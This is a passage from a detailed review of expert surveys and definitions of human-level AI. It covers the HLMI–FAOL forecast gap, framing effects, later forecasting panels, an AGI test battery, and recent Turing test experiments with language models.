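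These openings allow respondents to put FAOL later than HLMI without contradiction, but a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. In the example, the machines would only have to become 8% cheaper to take over the whole job. Coordination is likely to be a similarly small obstacle, because machines that outdo people at every separate task, including those in software engineering and robotics, would be very good at building a system that joins the tasks together.

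The difference between machines "existing" and machines that "could be built" makes the puzzle slightly worse, because it should make FAOL earlier if anything.

### Adoption, physical work and disruption

In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues offered two explanations based on their experience testing the questions. People may have taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually automated the jobs, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Or they may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The journal version omits both explanations.

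Adoption time probably added some years, but the FAOL group also answered about individual jobs under the same instruction. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that truck driving would be automatable within 10 years and retail sales within 13.5. These forecasts are too short to include decades of delay while companies replace their trucks and shop staff. Respondents could have expected much slower adoption in other jobs, such as those that need a license, but adoption there would have to take half a century longer to explain the gap.

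The physical-work explanation has less support, judging by the jobs respondents expected to be automated last. In 2023 the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and the arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). Some of these jobs require manual skill, most obviously in healthcare, but most respondents do not seem to have had manual trades such as plumbing in mind. In another part of the survey, the forecast for a machine that could wire a new house was 17 years, earlier than the forecast for HLMI.

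Perhaps the FAOL group expected wars or other disasters to interrupt science, since only the HLMI group had an instruction to assume otherwise. A rough calculation shows how much disruption this would take. Suppose both groups would have given the same forecast for an undisturbed world, and let $d(t)$ be the chance that a lasting disruption has prevented the milestone by year $t$. Then

$$F_{\text{FAOL}}(t) = \bigl(1 - d(t)\bigr)\,F_{\text{HLMI}}(t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d(t) = 1 - \frac{F_{\text{FAOL}}(t)}{F_{\text{HLMI}}(t)}.$$

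In 2047 the HLMI forecast is 50% and the FAOL forecast is under 20%, so $d$ must be more than 60%. In 2110 the forecasts are 80% and 50%, so $d$ is 37.5%. But the chance that a lasting disruption has already happened can't fall over time. A temporary setback from which science recovers by 2110 could produce this pattern, but respondents would have to think a serious setback before 2047 more likely than not. Disruption may account for part of the gap, but it is very unlikely to account for most of it.

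### Thinking of the last job

Answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) closely match answers to the question just before it, which asked about the occupation respondents thought would be automated last. In 2016 the median respondent put an even chance of automating that occupation 100 years away, and an even chance of FAOL 90 years away. For a 10% chance both medians were 50 years, and for a 90% chance both were 200. Many people seem to have thought of the hardest job to automate and then used roughly the same date for all jobs.

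It makes sense to date full automation of labor (FAOL) by the last occupation to become automatable, since all occupations are automatable only then. Not everyone answered this way, though. No job can become automatable after FAOL, so if the same people answered both questions, a median of 90 years for FAOL and 100 for the last job means that at least some of them gave two answers that can't both be right.

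Forecasts for the last occupation and for FAOL also moved together between 2022 and 2023. Among respondents who gave the number of years until an even chance, the average, excluding extreme answers, fell by about 32 years for the last occupation and 38 for FAOL, compared with 12 for HLMI and almost no change for truck drivers. The estimates of 32 and 38 years are imprecise (the 95% interval for the last occupation runs from 5 to 59 years), but they are consistent with respondents deriving the FAOL date from the hardest job.

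Yet part of the gap appears before respondents have thought about a last job. In 2016 the FAOL group's median forecast for automating AI researchers' work was 50 years, compared with 40 years for HLMI in the other group. In 2023 the combined forecasts put the automation of both surgeons' and AI researchers' work later than HLMI. A machine that can't do an AI researcher's work surely can't do every task, so asking about even one named job is enough to produce forecasts in the wrong order.

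Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex also found it odd that the 2016 survey's forecasts put the automation of AI research 80 years away and full automation about 40 years after that. He asked which job could take 40 years longer than AI research, and suspected a mixture of framing effects and people not understanding the question. He also suggested that AI researchers put their own job so late because they deal with its difficulties every day but have only a vague idea of what writing a bestseller involves. Consistent with this, respondents in 2023 often named computing jobs among the "last" occupations to be automated. If this explanation is right, going through particular jobs makes people notice obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

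### Reading "every task" too loosely

Some respondents were careless. In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about dates gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time. But carelessness should affect both groups alike, adding noise to both dates without pushing them decades apart. People would have to misread one of the questions in a particular direction to produce the gap, for instance by taking "every task" to mean most tasks, or to describe AI that is about as capable as a person overall.

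Answers to a third set of questions give some support to this. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need another 15 years at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL.

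A median describes the typical area of AI, and the last area to reach human level should take longer. The HLMI group's date is only five years later than the typical area's, so its members may have been thinking of ordinary tasks instead of the hardest one. The FAOL group is very unlikely to have done this, because its members had just answered a question that required them to look for the hardest job. The comparison is only suggestive, because Grace and colleagues warn that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before machines can do every task, since some areas are methods that may turn out to be unnecessary.

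If this account is correct, the FAOL date is closer to what both definitions literally require, and the much better-known HLMI date reflects an easier question than the one the survey asked. But people who have just spent a minute thinking about the hardest job they can think of may exaggerate how hard it is. We can't tell from the surveys which group was closer to the truth. We also can't separate the effect of the word "occupation" from the effect of the five jobs, because everyone who saw the FAOL definition had also gone through the jobs.

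### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Grace and colleagues ran their other experiment at the same time. They gave part of each group fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the rest fixed years and asked for the probabilities. A perfectly consistent forecaster would give equivalent answers to both, but in 2023 the forecast wait for HLMI was twice as long with fixed years as with fixed probabilities.

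The raw answers from 2016 show the inconsistency. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The survey asked about 40 years because of a typo. The designers had meant to ask about 50 years, as they did for occupations, and they kept 40 in later rounds for consistency.

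*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* estimates that the fixed-probabilities framing shortened the expected wait for HLMI in the 2016 survey by about 29%, after controlling for gender, seniority, citations and region. The estimate is uncertain ($p = 0.044$), but the same effect appeared in all the survey's forecasting questions and in pilot studies. When the 2023 survey asked about the occupation of retail salesperson, about 85% of respondents who had to name the year with a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier, but only about half of those who had to give the probability for 2043 said 50% or more.

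This framing effect can't have caused the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because both groups contained both framings, and the gap appears under each framing. But the two effects add up. In October 2023, researchers from the same population gave a median of 20 years until an even chance of HLMI, and a median probability of only 10% that FAOL would arrive within 50 years. A reporter who had only one of these figures could have written either that experts expected machines to overtake people at everything by the early 2040s or that they thought this unlikely before the 2070s, depending on the figure.

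The framing also matters when comparing surveys. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities in 2012, so their 2040 should be compared with the 2016 median from the same framing, which AI Impacts gives as 2057, rather than with the combined 2061. Framing is less likely to explain the fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, because even the later of the two framings in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast.

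Psychologists who study forecasting had documented the difference before 2016, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that their work gives no clear guidance on which framing to trust.

### One headline date or two

Adamczewski argues that if HLMI and FAOL are two framings of one question, analysts should pool the answers, as they already do for the fixed-year and fixed-probability framings. He gave the HLMI and FAOL groups equal weight and used the median forecast instead of the average. The pooled forecast was a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

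He also had a practical reason. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers of this literature would mostly see the HLMI date without learning that the FAOL date from the same survey is 69 years later.

Pooling prevents that kind of selection. But the 2073 date combines forecasts from groups that disagreed strongly, and it makes sense only if they were forecasting the same event. If some respondents saw occupations as more than bundles of tasks, the pooled date isn't a forecast of any single milestone. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement. Reporting both dates takes a few more words but doesn't require deciding what the respondents meant.

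The survey's designers still give no definite cause for the gap. In the October 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues call the gap a framing effect "insofar as" the two milestones are the same event, but add that participants may think of them as less closely connected. They also acknowledge that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question can move the answers this far, even the average answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

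Later that month, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace listed inconsistency between framings first among the survey's serious limitations. She did not specifically explain the HLMI–FAOL gap. She said the team had kept every framing in later rounds because the early rounds had shown how sensitive the answers were to framing, and that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

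Grace also said she had run a fourth round in 2024 and promised its results soon, but they had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026. She describes the questions as almost identical every year, so the new round will probably show whether the gap has persisted, but not which difference between the two packages causes it.

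## How later surveys kept, changed or abandoned the 2016 wording

AI Impacts kept its questions almost unchanged so it could compare rounds. Researchers running their own surveys after 2016 were freer to change the definition, and most did. Some asked about a share of paid work, as Nilsson had, and others stopped asking when a single milestone would be reached.

### What share of paid tasks?

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reported a survey of people who attended three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Of the 164 who completed it, 119 came from two mainstream conferences and 45 from a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague. The questions were about "human tasks", meaning all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and did not use any name for human-level AI.

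The word "currently" pointed respondents to today's work, which the 2012 definition had not done. "Unique" suggests that each kind of task counts once, however many people do it, but respondents still had to decide how finely to divide the work. The survey also distinguished tasks from jobs, giving the example of an AI system that can do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

The median respondent to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey thought that AI could already feasibly do 21.5% of human tasks, and expected this to rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The survey also asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks at least as well as a typical human. It asked the 90% and 99% questions twice, once about separate systems taken together and once about a single "broadly capable" system. Asking both ways resolved the ambiguity that had led J. Mark Bishop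 to answer "never" in 2012.

| What AI can do | Median years until a 50% chance | Respondents whose answer meant "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, separate systems | 10 | 5 |
| 90% of tasks, separate systems | 25 | 6 |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 32.5 | 8 |
| 99% of tasks, separate systems | 50 | 15 |
| 99% of tasks, one broad system | 50 | 15 |

The forecast wait doubled when the threshold rose from 90% to 99% of tasks. The same people answered both questions, so differences between groups of respondents can't explain the increase. This is some of the best evidence that the share of tasks required affects the forecast date, and it suggests that the 2016 phrase "every task" leads to later forecasts. But respondents saw the percentages in ascending order, and anyone who has just given a date for 90% will naturally give a later one for 99%. People who saw only the 99% question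 might have given an earlier date.

Requiring a single system mattered less. It added seven and a half years at 90% coverage. At 99%, it didn't change the median, though the combined forecasts still differed by six years. Perhaps respondents thought that any collection of systems able to do 99% of paid tasks would have to include a very general one.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues kept the idea of feasibility but had no cost clause. Like the 2012 survey, they used a "typical human" as the point of comparison. They discuss both the 2012 and 2016 surveys but don't say they took the phrase from either.

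### The median paid worker returns

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both the 2016 survey and the next large one. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported forecasts they had collected mostly in autumn 2019 from researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked 289 of these researchers about "human-level machine intelligence", which would exist when machines could collectively perform "almost all tasks (> 90% of all tasks) that are economically relevant", and perform each one "better than the median human paid to do that task".

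This wording fixes several weaknesses of the 2016 definition. It specifies which worker the machine has to beat, and "collectively" allows different machines to do different tasks. "Economically relevant" seems to exclude things nobody pays for, such as daydreaming. The 90% threshold prevents one obscure skill from delaying the milestone. But the wording drops the cost clause, so a machine that costs a thousand times a worker's wage would count.

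Muehlhauser's 2015 definition also combined a high percentage with a median paid worker. Zhang and colleagues cite no source when they define the term, so the similarity does not show that they drew on his definition. They also use "HLMI" for both human-level and high-level machine intelligence, which gives the label a third meaning. In their abstract, they describe it as the ability to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now, which is loose enough to cover both the 2016 definition and their own.

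The combined forecast in 2019 gave a 50% chance of reaching the survey's milestone by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with the same method, they got 2058 and concluded that opinion had been stable. But the 2019 milestone is easier to reach, so researchers whose views had not changed should have given an earlier date. Either researchers had become more cautious or they paid little attention to the wording.

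The survey included a small test of these explanations. Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and gave them the 2016 definition again. They matched the answers of 49 people across the two surveys, and the group's combined date for an even chance of meeting that definition moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this 14-year shift is not statistically significant.

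Taken at face value, the result favors growing caution. The date moved 14 years among people who saw the same words twice, but only two years between the 2016 respondents and the new ones, who saw an easier definition. If opinion had changed equally in both groups, the easier wording would have brought the date forward by

$$(2076 - 2062) - (2060 - 2058) = 12 \text{ years}.$$

This estimate depends on a shift that may be due to chance, so the true effect could be zero or well over 12 years.

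### The same words and a much earlier date

A more recent survey kept the core of the 2016 definition but produced very different forecasts. The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI progress, invited people to forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, analyzed the results with the AI Digest and another group. Half of the 421 respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

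In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the median respondent who had to name a year gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within about 20 years, or by around 2043. Little more than a year later, the AI Digest respondents gave a date 13 years earlier, though the definition was essentially the same.

The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, which probably attracted people who already expected rapid progress. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of them had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents put the chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, above 10%.

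Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher AI test scores for 2025 than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. These forecasts don't show whether respondents were right about HLMI. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect fast progress on such tests and still expect HLMI late, because they may doubt that the scores indicate much about AI's ability to do real work.

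Epoch AI also remarks that the definition "seemingly" includes robotics. Nine years after AI Impacts wrote it, it was still unclear to readers whether "every task" includes physical tasks.

### Why the dates can't be compared directly

The table compares these surveys with the 2016 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey. The figures from Gruetzemacher and colleagues are for separate systems.

| Survey | Coverage | Comparator | Cost clause | Forecasts | Even chance by |
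|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task | Human workers | Yes | 259 | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | Typical human | No | 164 | 2043 |
| Zhang and colleagues, new respondents, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median paid worker | No | 289 | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, recontacted, 2019 | Every task | Human workers | Yes | 49 | 2076 |
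| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | Human workers | Yes | 1,714 | 2047 |
| AI Digest, analyzed by Epoch AI | Every task | Human workers | Yes | 421 | 2030, for half of respondents |

The dates don't follow the difficulty of the definitions. The earliest belongs to one of the strictest. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the dates from two surveys, the difference between them has at least four parts:

$$D_B - D_A = \text{wording} + \text{respondents} + \text{time of asking} + \text{method}.$$

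A reader knows only the total. Each of the other three parts can easily be as large as any plausible effect of wording.

In the 2018 survey, respondents from the human-level AI conference expected every milestone significantly earlier than those from the mainstream conferences. In one analysis by Zhang and colleagues, researchers with first degrees from Asia gave waits 49% shorter than those with first degrees from North America. This complicates the comparison between the study's own two groups, because people educated in Asia were less likely than others to answer the second time. The timing of a survey matters too, since the AI Impacts date moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023 with the definition unchanged.

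Method may be the most misleading of the four, because it rarely appears beside the headline date. The 2018 and 2019 surveys had similar thresholds of about 90% of paid tasks, but their headline dates are 17 years apart. The 2019 definition is somewhat stricter, since the machine has to do better than a median paid worker. That could explain part of the gap, but the surveys also framed the question differently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only the fixed-probabilities framing for these forecasts in 2018, while Zhang and colleagues used both framings in 2019 and found that fixed probabilities made the wait 57% shorter.

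A rough calculation shows how much that could explain. The combined wait in 2019 was 41 years. Suppose it was the geometric mean of the waits under the two framings, and that the wait with fixed probabilities was 43% of the wait with fixed years. The fixed-probabilities wait is then

$$41 \times \sqrt{0.43} \approx 27 \text{ years},$$

which is close to the 25 years from 2018. So the framing alone might account for nearly the whole gap, with little left over for the comparator. The calculation doesn't show that the comparator had no effect, since a difference between the respondents could have hidden it. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would have to give different definitions at random to people from the same group at the same time, with the same framing.

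### Three scenarios instead of a threshold

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, a panel that it planned to question every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. The panel has more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. It also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and a sample of the public.

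One of LEAP's first questions described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Each description lists several paragraphs of feats, and this report includes shortened versions of some of them.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
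| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept and edit as usual | Novels good enough for a major prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Robo-taxis can | They can also go off-road, and are 99.9% safer |

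This is a task-list criterion, but it includes many more feats than Simon and Newell's list, and AI doesn't need to perform all of them. Unlike under the 2016 definition, a single missing skill can't delay the result, because panelists only have to say which scenario fits best. However, somebody has to judge the overall fit if, for example, AI writes superb novels but can't empty a dishwasher.

The instructions share two features with the 2016 definition, though there is no sign that the panel's designers took them from there. Respondents are to consider what AI can do, even if regulation or custom prevents its use. An ability also counts only if the computing cost is no higher than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional for the same amount of time. Fixing the year of the salary improves on the 2016 wording, "more cheaply than human workers", because the standard can't become harder to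 meet when competition from machines drives wages down. But the limit covers only computing costs, so a robot with a very expensive body might still qualify.

LEAP also made its own panelists the judges of the outcome. It asked each respondent what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

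The institute first described these figures as the chances of each scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that respondents had judged only which of the three scenarios would best match reality, which doesn't require any of them to come true in full. The institute agreed to correct the description.

The commenter was also right to suspect a more serious error, which was treating an expected share of votes as a probability. Suppose a forecaster is sure that 2030 will be a borderline case in which 30% of panelists choose rapid progress, 60% moderate and 10% slow. The forecaster should answer "30%" for rapid progress, despite seeing no chance that it will win the vote. Respondents were giving something like this expected share, which equals the probability that rapid progress wins only if the panelists are certain to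 be unanimous. In December 2025 the institute revised its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

Some readers also complained that even the "slow" scenario described a lot of progress, leaving no option for people who expected less. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds, and that the question was never meant to capture extreme possibilities. That is a fair defense, but it means that choosing the slow scenario reveals little about what a respondent expects.

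Questions about dates later returned alongside the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later wave in which panelists forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and when the world would reach the rapid scenario.

### Forecasting the labor market directly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used almost the same three scenarios but asked mainly about their consequences for the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The experts earned $100 an hour. The survey took eight hours on average, compared with an estimated median of 12 minutes for the 2016 AI Impacts questionnaire.

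A later survey of economists avoided LEAP's problem with vote shares by asking for the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario most often. Economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Their answers are not independent of LEAP's, because respondents saw the LEAP panel's average vote shares in the question. The share for moderate progress was 48%, almost the same as the economists' 47%. Some economists may have used the vote share as a starting point, though it was the answer to a different question.

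Respondents then forecast economic statistics based on their overall expectations, and again for each of the three scenarios, assuming it had occurred by 2030. The table shows the overall forecasts and those for the rapid-progress scenario. The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Economists' median forecast | Around 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
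| Labor force participation, overall expectation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Labor force participation, rapid scenario | | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| Annual economic growth, overall expectation | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual economic growth, rapid scenario | | 3.3% | 3.5% |

The main advantage of this approach is that it uses figures government agencies already publish, so nobody will have to decide in 2050 whether machines are "human-level" or what a typical human is.

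But labor force participation is a poor measure of what machines can do, for much the same reasons as the displacement of office workers was in RAND's 1964 study. The rate also falls as the population ages. Even under slow AI progress, economists expected it to drop to 59.2% by 2050. Karger and colleagues estimated AI's contribution by comparing the slow and rapid scenarios. From 62% in early 2026, the rate would fall by 7 points in the rapid scenario and 2.8 in the slow one, so faster AI progress would account for about 60% of the larger fall. They round this to "roughly half", or about 10 million jobs, and warn that the two scenarios may also differ in other ways.

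Asking about outcomes under different scenarios shows how experts expect AI to affect the economy, which a single capability threshold can't. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, yet the median economist expected 55% of adults to be in the labor force twenty years later. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives economists' 80% range for that figure as 45.5% to 61%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would exist. If so, a more reliable date for HLMI would resolve only the smaller part of their disagreement.

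Likewise, the late date for full automation of labor (FAOL) in the AI Impacts surveys is not a forecast of when jobs will disappear.

### Testing work or testing abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities, and leave the economy out of their definition. Their test draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analyzing over a century of results from human ability tests. They divide cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

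In October 2025, "A Definition of AGI" scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

One argument for a battery like this is that a system can work around an ability it lacks. For example, a system with no lasting memory can reread a huge amount of text each time someone uses it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds are inefficient, fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, and make a system look more general than it is. Someone who looked only at finished work might not notice the missing ability until the tasks got longer. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that commercial value is a bad sign of intelligence, since the iPhone earns billions of dollars but isn't intelligent.

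A battery of tests also has a more sensible human standard than the employment test. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the machine with one person rather than a whole workforce, although many graduates wouldn't have the mastery of all ten areas that a full score requires. People can also use the battery to score machines now, whereas a survey milestone usually doesn't measure progress until it is met.

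The older objection to feats applies here too, since a program built for the tests might pass them and be able to do nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on them. They also recommend reporting all ten scores, not just the total, because a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by an inability to remember anything new.

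The argument for thresholds on work is that most people who ask when human-level AI will arrive are asking about its effects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and they deliberately include collections of narrow systems. A thousand such systems might put most of the workforce out of a job even if each scored close to zero on the battery. Conversely, a machine with a perfect score might replace few workers because it had no body, cost more than the people it could replace, and lacked the knowledge needed for trades such as plumbing.

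For a survey about social consequences, a threshold on work therefore seems the better choice, preferably with a stated percentage and price. An employer has no reason to care whether a machine stores memories like a person if the work gets done. The test battery is better at showing what current systems lack. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept this division, because they leave economic measures to others and list "Replacement AI" as a separate concept, meaning AI that "performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably", including physical ones, and so makes human labor obsolete. This nearly matches the 2016 definition of HLMI, with "almost all" in place of "every", but they cite no source for it.

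### How one review sorts the definitions

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, which had published Gordon and Helmer's study in 1964, sorts existing definitions into eight kinds. Two are about doing most paid work or most professions, and a third is about beating the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A fourth, which includes Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, is about matching human cognitive abilities. The other four concern AI that pursues its own goals, improves itself, automates science or transforms society.

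Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages: a capability first exists, then people use it widely, and then it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. The 2016 definitions and LEAP's scenarios concern the first stage, while the participation rate concerns the last.

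However, the review wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were told in the questionnaire to ignore adoption.

It also mixes up the two main meanings of HLMI. The summary correctly describes the surveys' milestone as machines outperforming people at every task, but later chapters apply the 2012 definition to the 2023 results. Readers of those chapters would think that researchers gave 2047 as the date for the easier 2012 milestone. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors checked it, but people had confused the two definitions long before that, including the designers of the 2016 survey.

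## Which criteria AI systems have met, and what that shows about the definitions

Machines have not met the older criteria (passing for people, performing the listed feats and doing people's jobs) at about the same time. Nobody could check whether they would while machines were far from meeting any of them. By December 2026, chatbots had passed a common version of the Turing test, and AI had solved mathematical problems of a kind that researchers in 2023 expected AI to solve only after HLMI. But nobody has shown that machines can do most people's jobs.

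### Passing for a person in conversation

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 500 people. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person or a program for five minutes, then decided which it was. The programs were ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, and two of OpenAI's large language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Interrogators judged real people to be human in 67% of conversations, GPT-4 in 54%, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%.

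Whether GPT-4's 54% counts as a pass depends on the threshold. Jones and Bergen counted a program as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at identifying it, provided the same method could show that they were able to identify ELIZA as a machine. GPT-4 would have failed if the test had required it to be judged human as often as real people were, because their rate of 67% was higher by a statistically significant margin.

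A three-party game, which is closer to Turing's, avoids this problem. The interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person should win half its games. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analyzed 1,023 such games, each five minutes long, played by students and paid online participants. Some of the language models were instructed to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

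| Program | Games in which interrogators chose it over the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be human more often than the people it competed against. This is possible because interrogators can only compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a program may fit their idea of a human better than a particular person does.

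Interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona, far below the 70% in Turing's forecast. But ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, came close to that figure, with interrogators right 77% of the time.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that the test doesn't measure general ability. Interrogators found GPT-4o and ELIZA about equally easy to detect, even though GPT-4o can translate, write programs and answer questions about the law, and ELIZA can do none of these. The persona also doubled GPT-4.5's share of wins without making the model more capable in any other way.

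Interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a real person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, but says they are better at seeming human than at working out for themselves how to do so. The machine in Turing's sample dialogue got a sum wrong, so he had some idea that errors would help, but he also expected interrogators to ask about chess and poetry. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence alone isn't enough to pass.

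### Disputes over the pass

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that claims of a pass are premature, because earlier experimenters imposed time limits and pass marks that Turing never set. They let interrogators take as long as they liked, and the interrogator correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. Turing had asked whether a machine would fool the interrogator as often as a man pretending to be a woman, so they also ran 37 games with a man in that role. Interrogators were right in only 16 of those, so GPT-4-Turbo did far worse than the men.

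Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short games may explain the earlier passes, but their own results give this little support. The length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right, and half of their games with the machine lasted less than about 12 minutes. When Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with games fixed at 15 minutes, interrogators still chose GPT-5 over the person in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, but ELIZA in only 17%.

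The choice of model and its instructions seem a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, because it cost less than GPT-4, and they told it to answer in formal language. Jones and Bergen's successful models used slang, and the same models did much worse without a persona. The failure of a weak model with an unhelpful prompt doesn't show that no machine passes.

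A more recent experiment also removed the time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, and expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English. The model wrote its own instructions, and the experimenters added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Segersven and Henttonen score this as

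$$\text{IR} = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all games}} = \frac{17 - 16}{36} \approx 0.03,$$

where 1 means that the judges were always right and 0 means that they did no better than chance.

This counts as a pass, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges have a moderate ability to spot the machine. The 95% interval for the score, estimated from the spread of the answers, runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right about twice as often as wrong. Colloquial Finnish misled them most, and many took it as a sign of a human writer. Judgments based on language were wrong more often than right, while questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models worked better.

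Machines have done much worse when judges can hear them. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played short recorded conversations to 397 people, who judged each of nine speech systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time. They judged real speakers to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems gave answers that made sense, but they spoke with too regular a rhythm and stress and rarely hesitated. The systems were from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Turing deliberately excluded voices from his game, but someone who defines human-level AI as behaving like a person might well want to include them.

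Judges' experience with AI may also affect which programs pass. Li and colleagues found that the people most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect. If people do learn to recognize AI, a milestone that depends on human judges has no fixed standard, and the same program could pass one year and fail a few years later.

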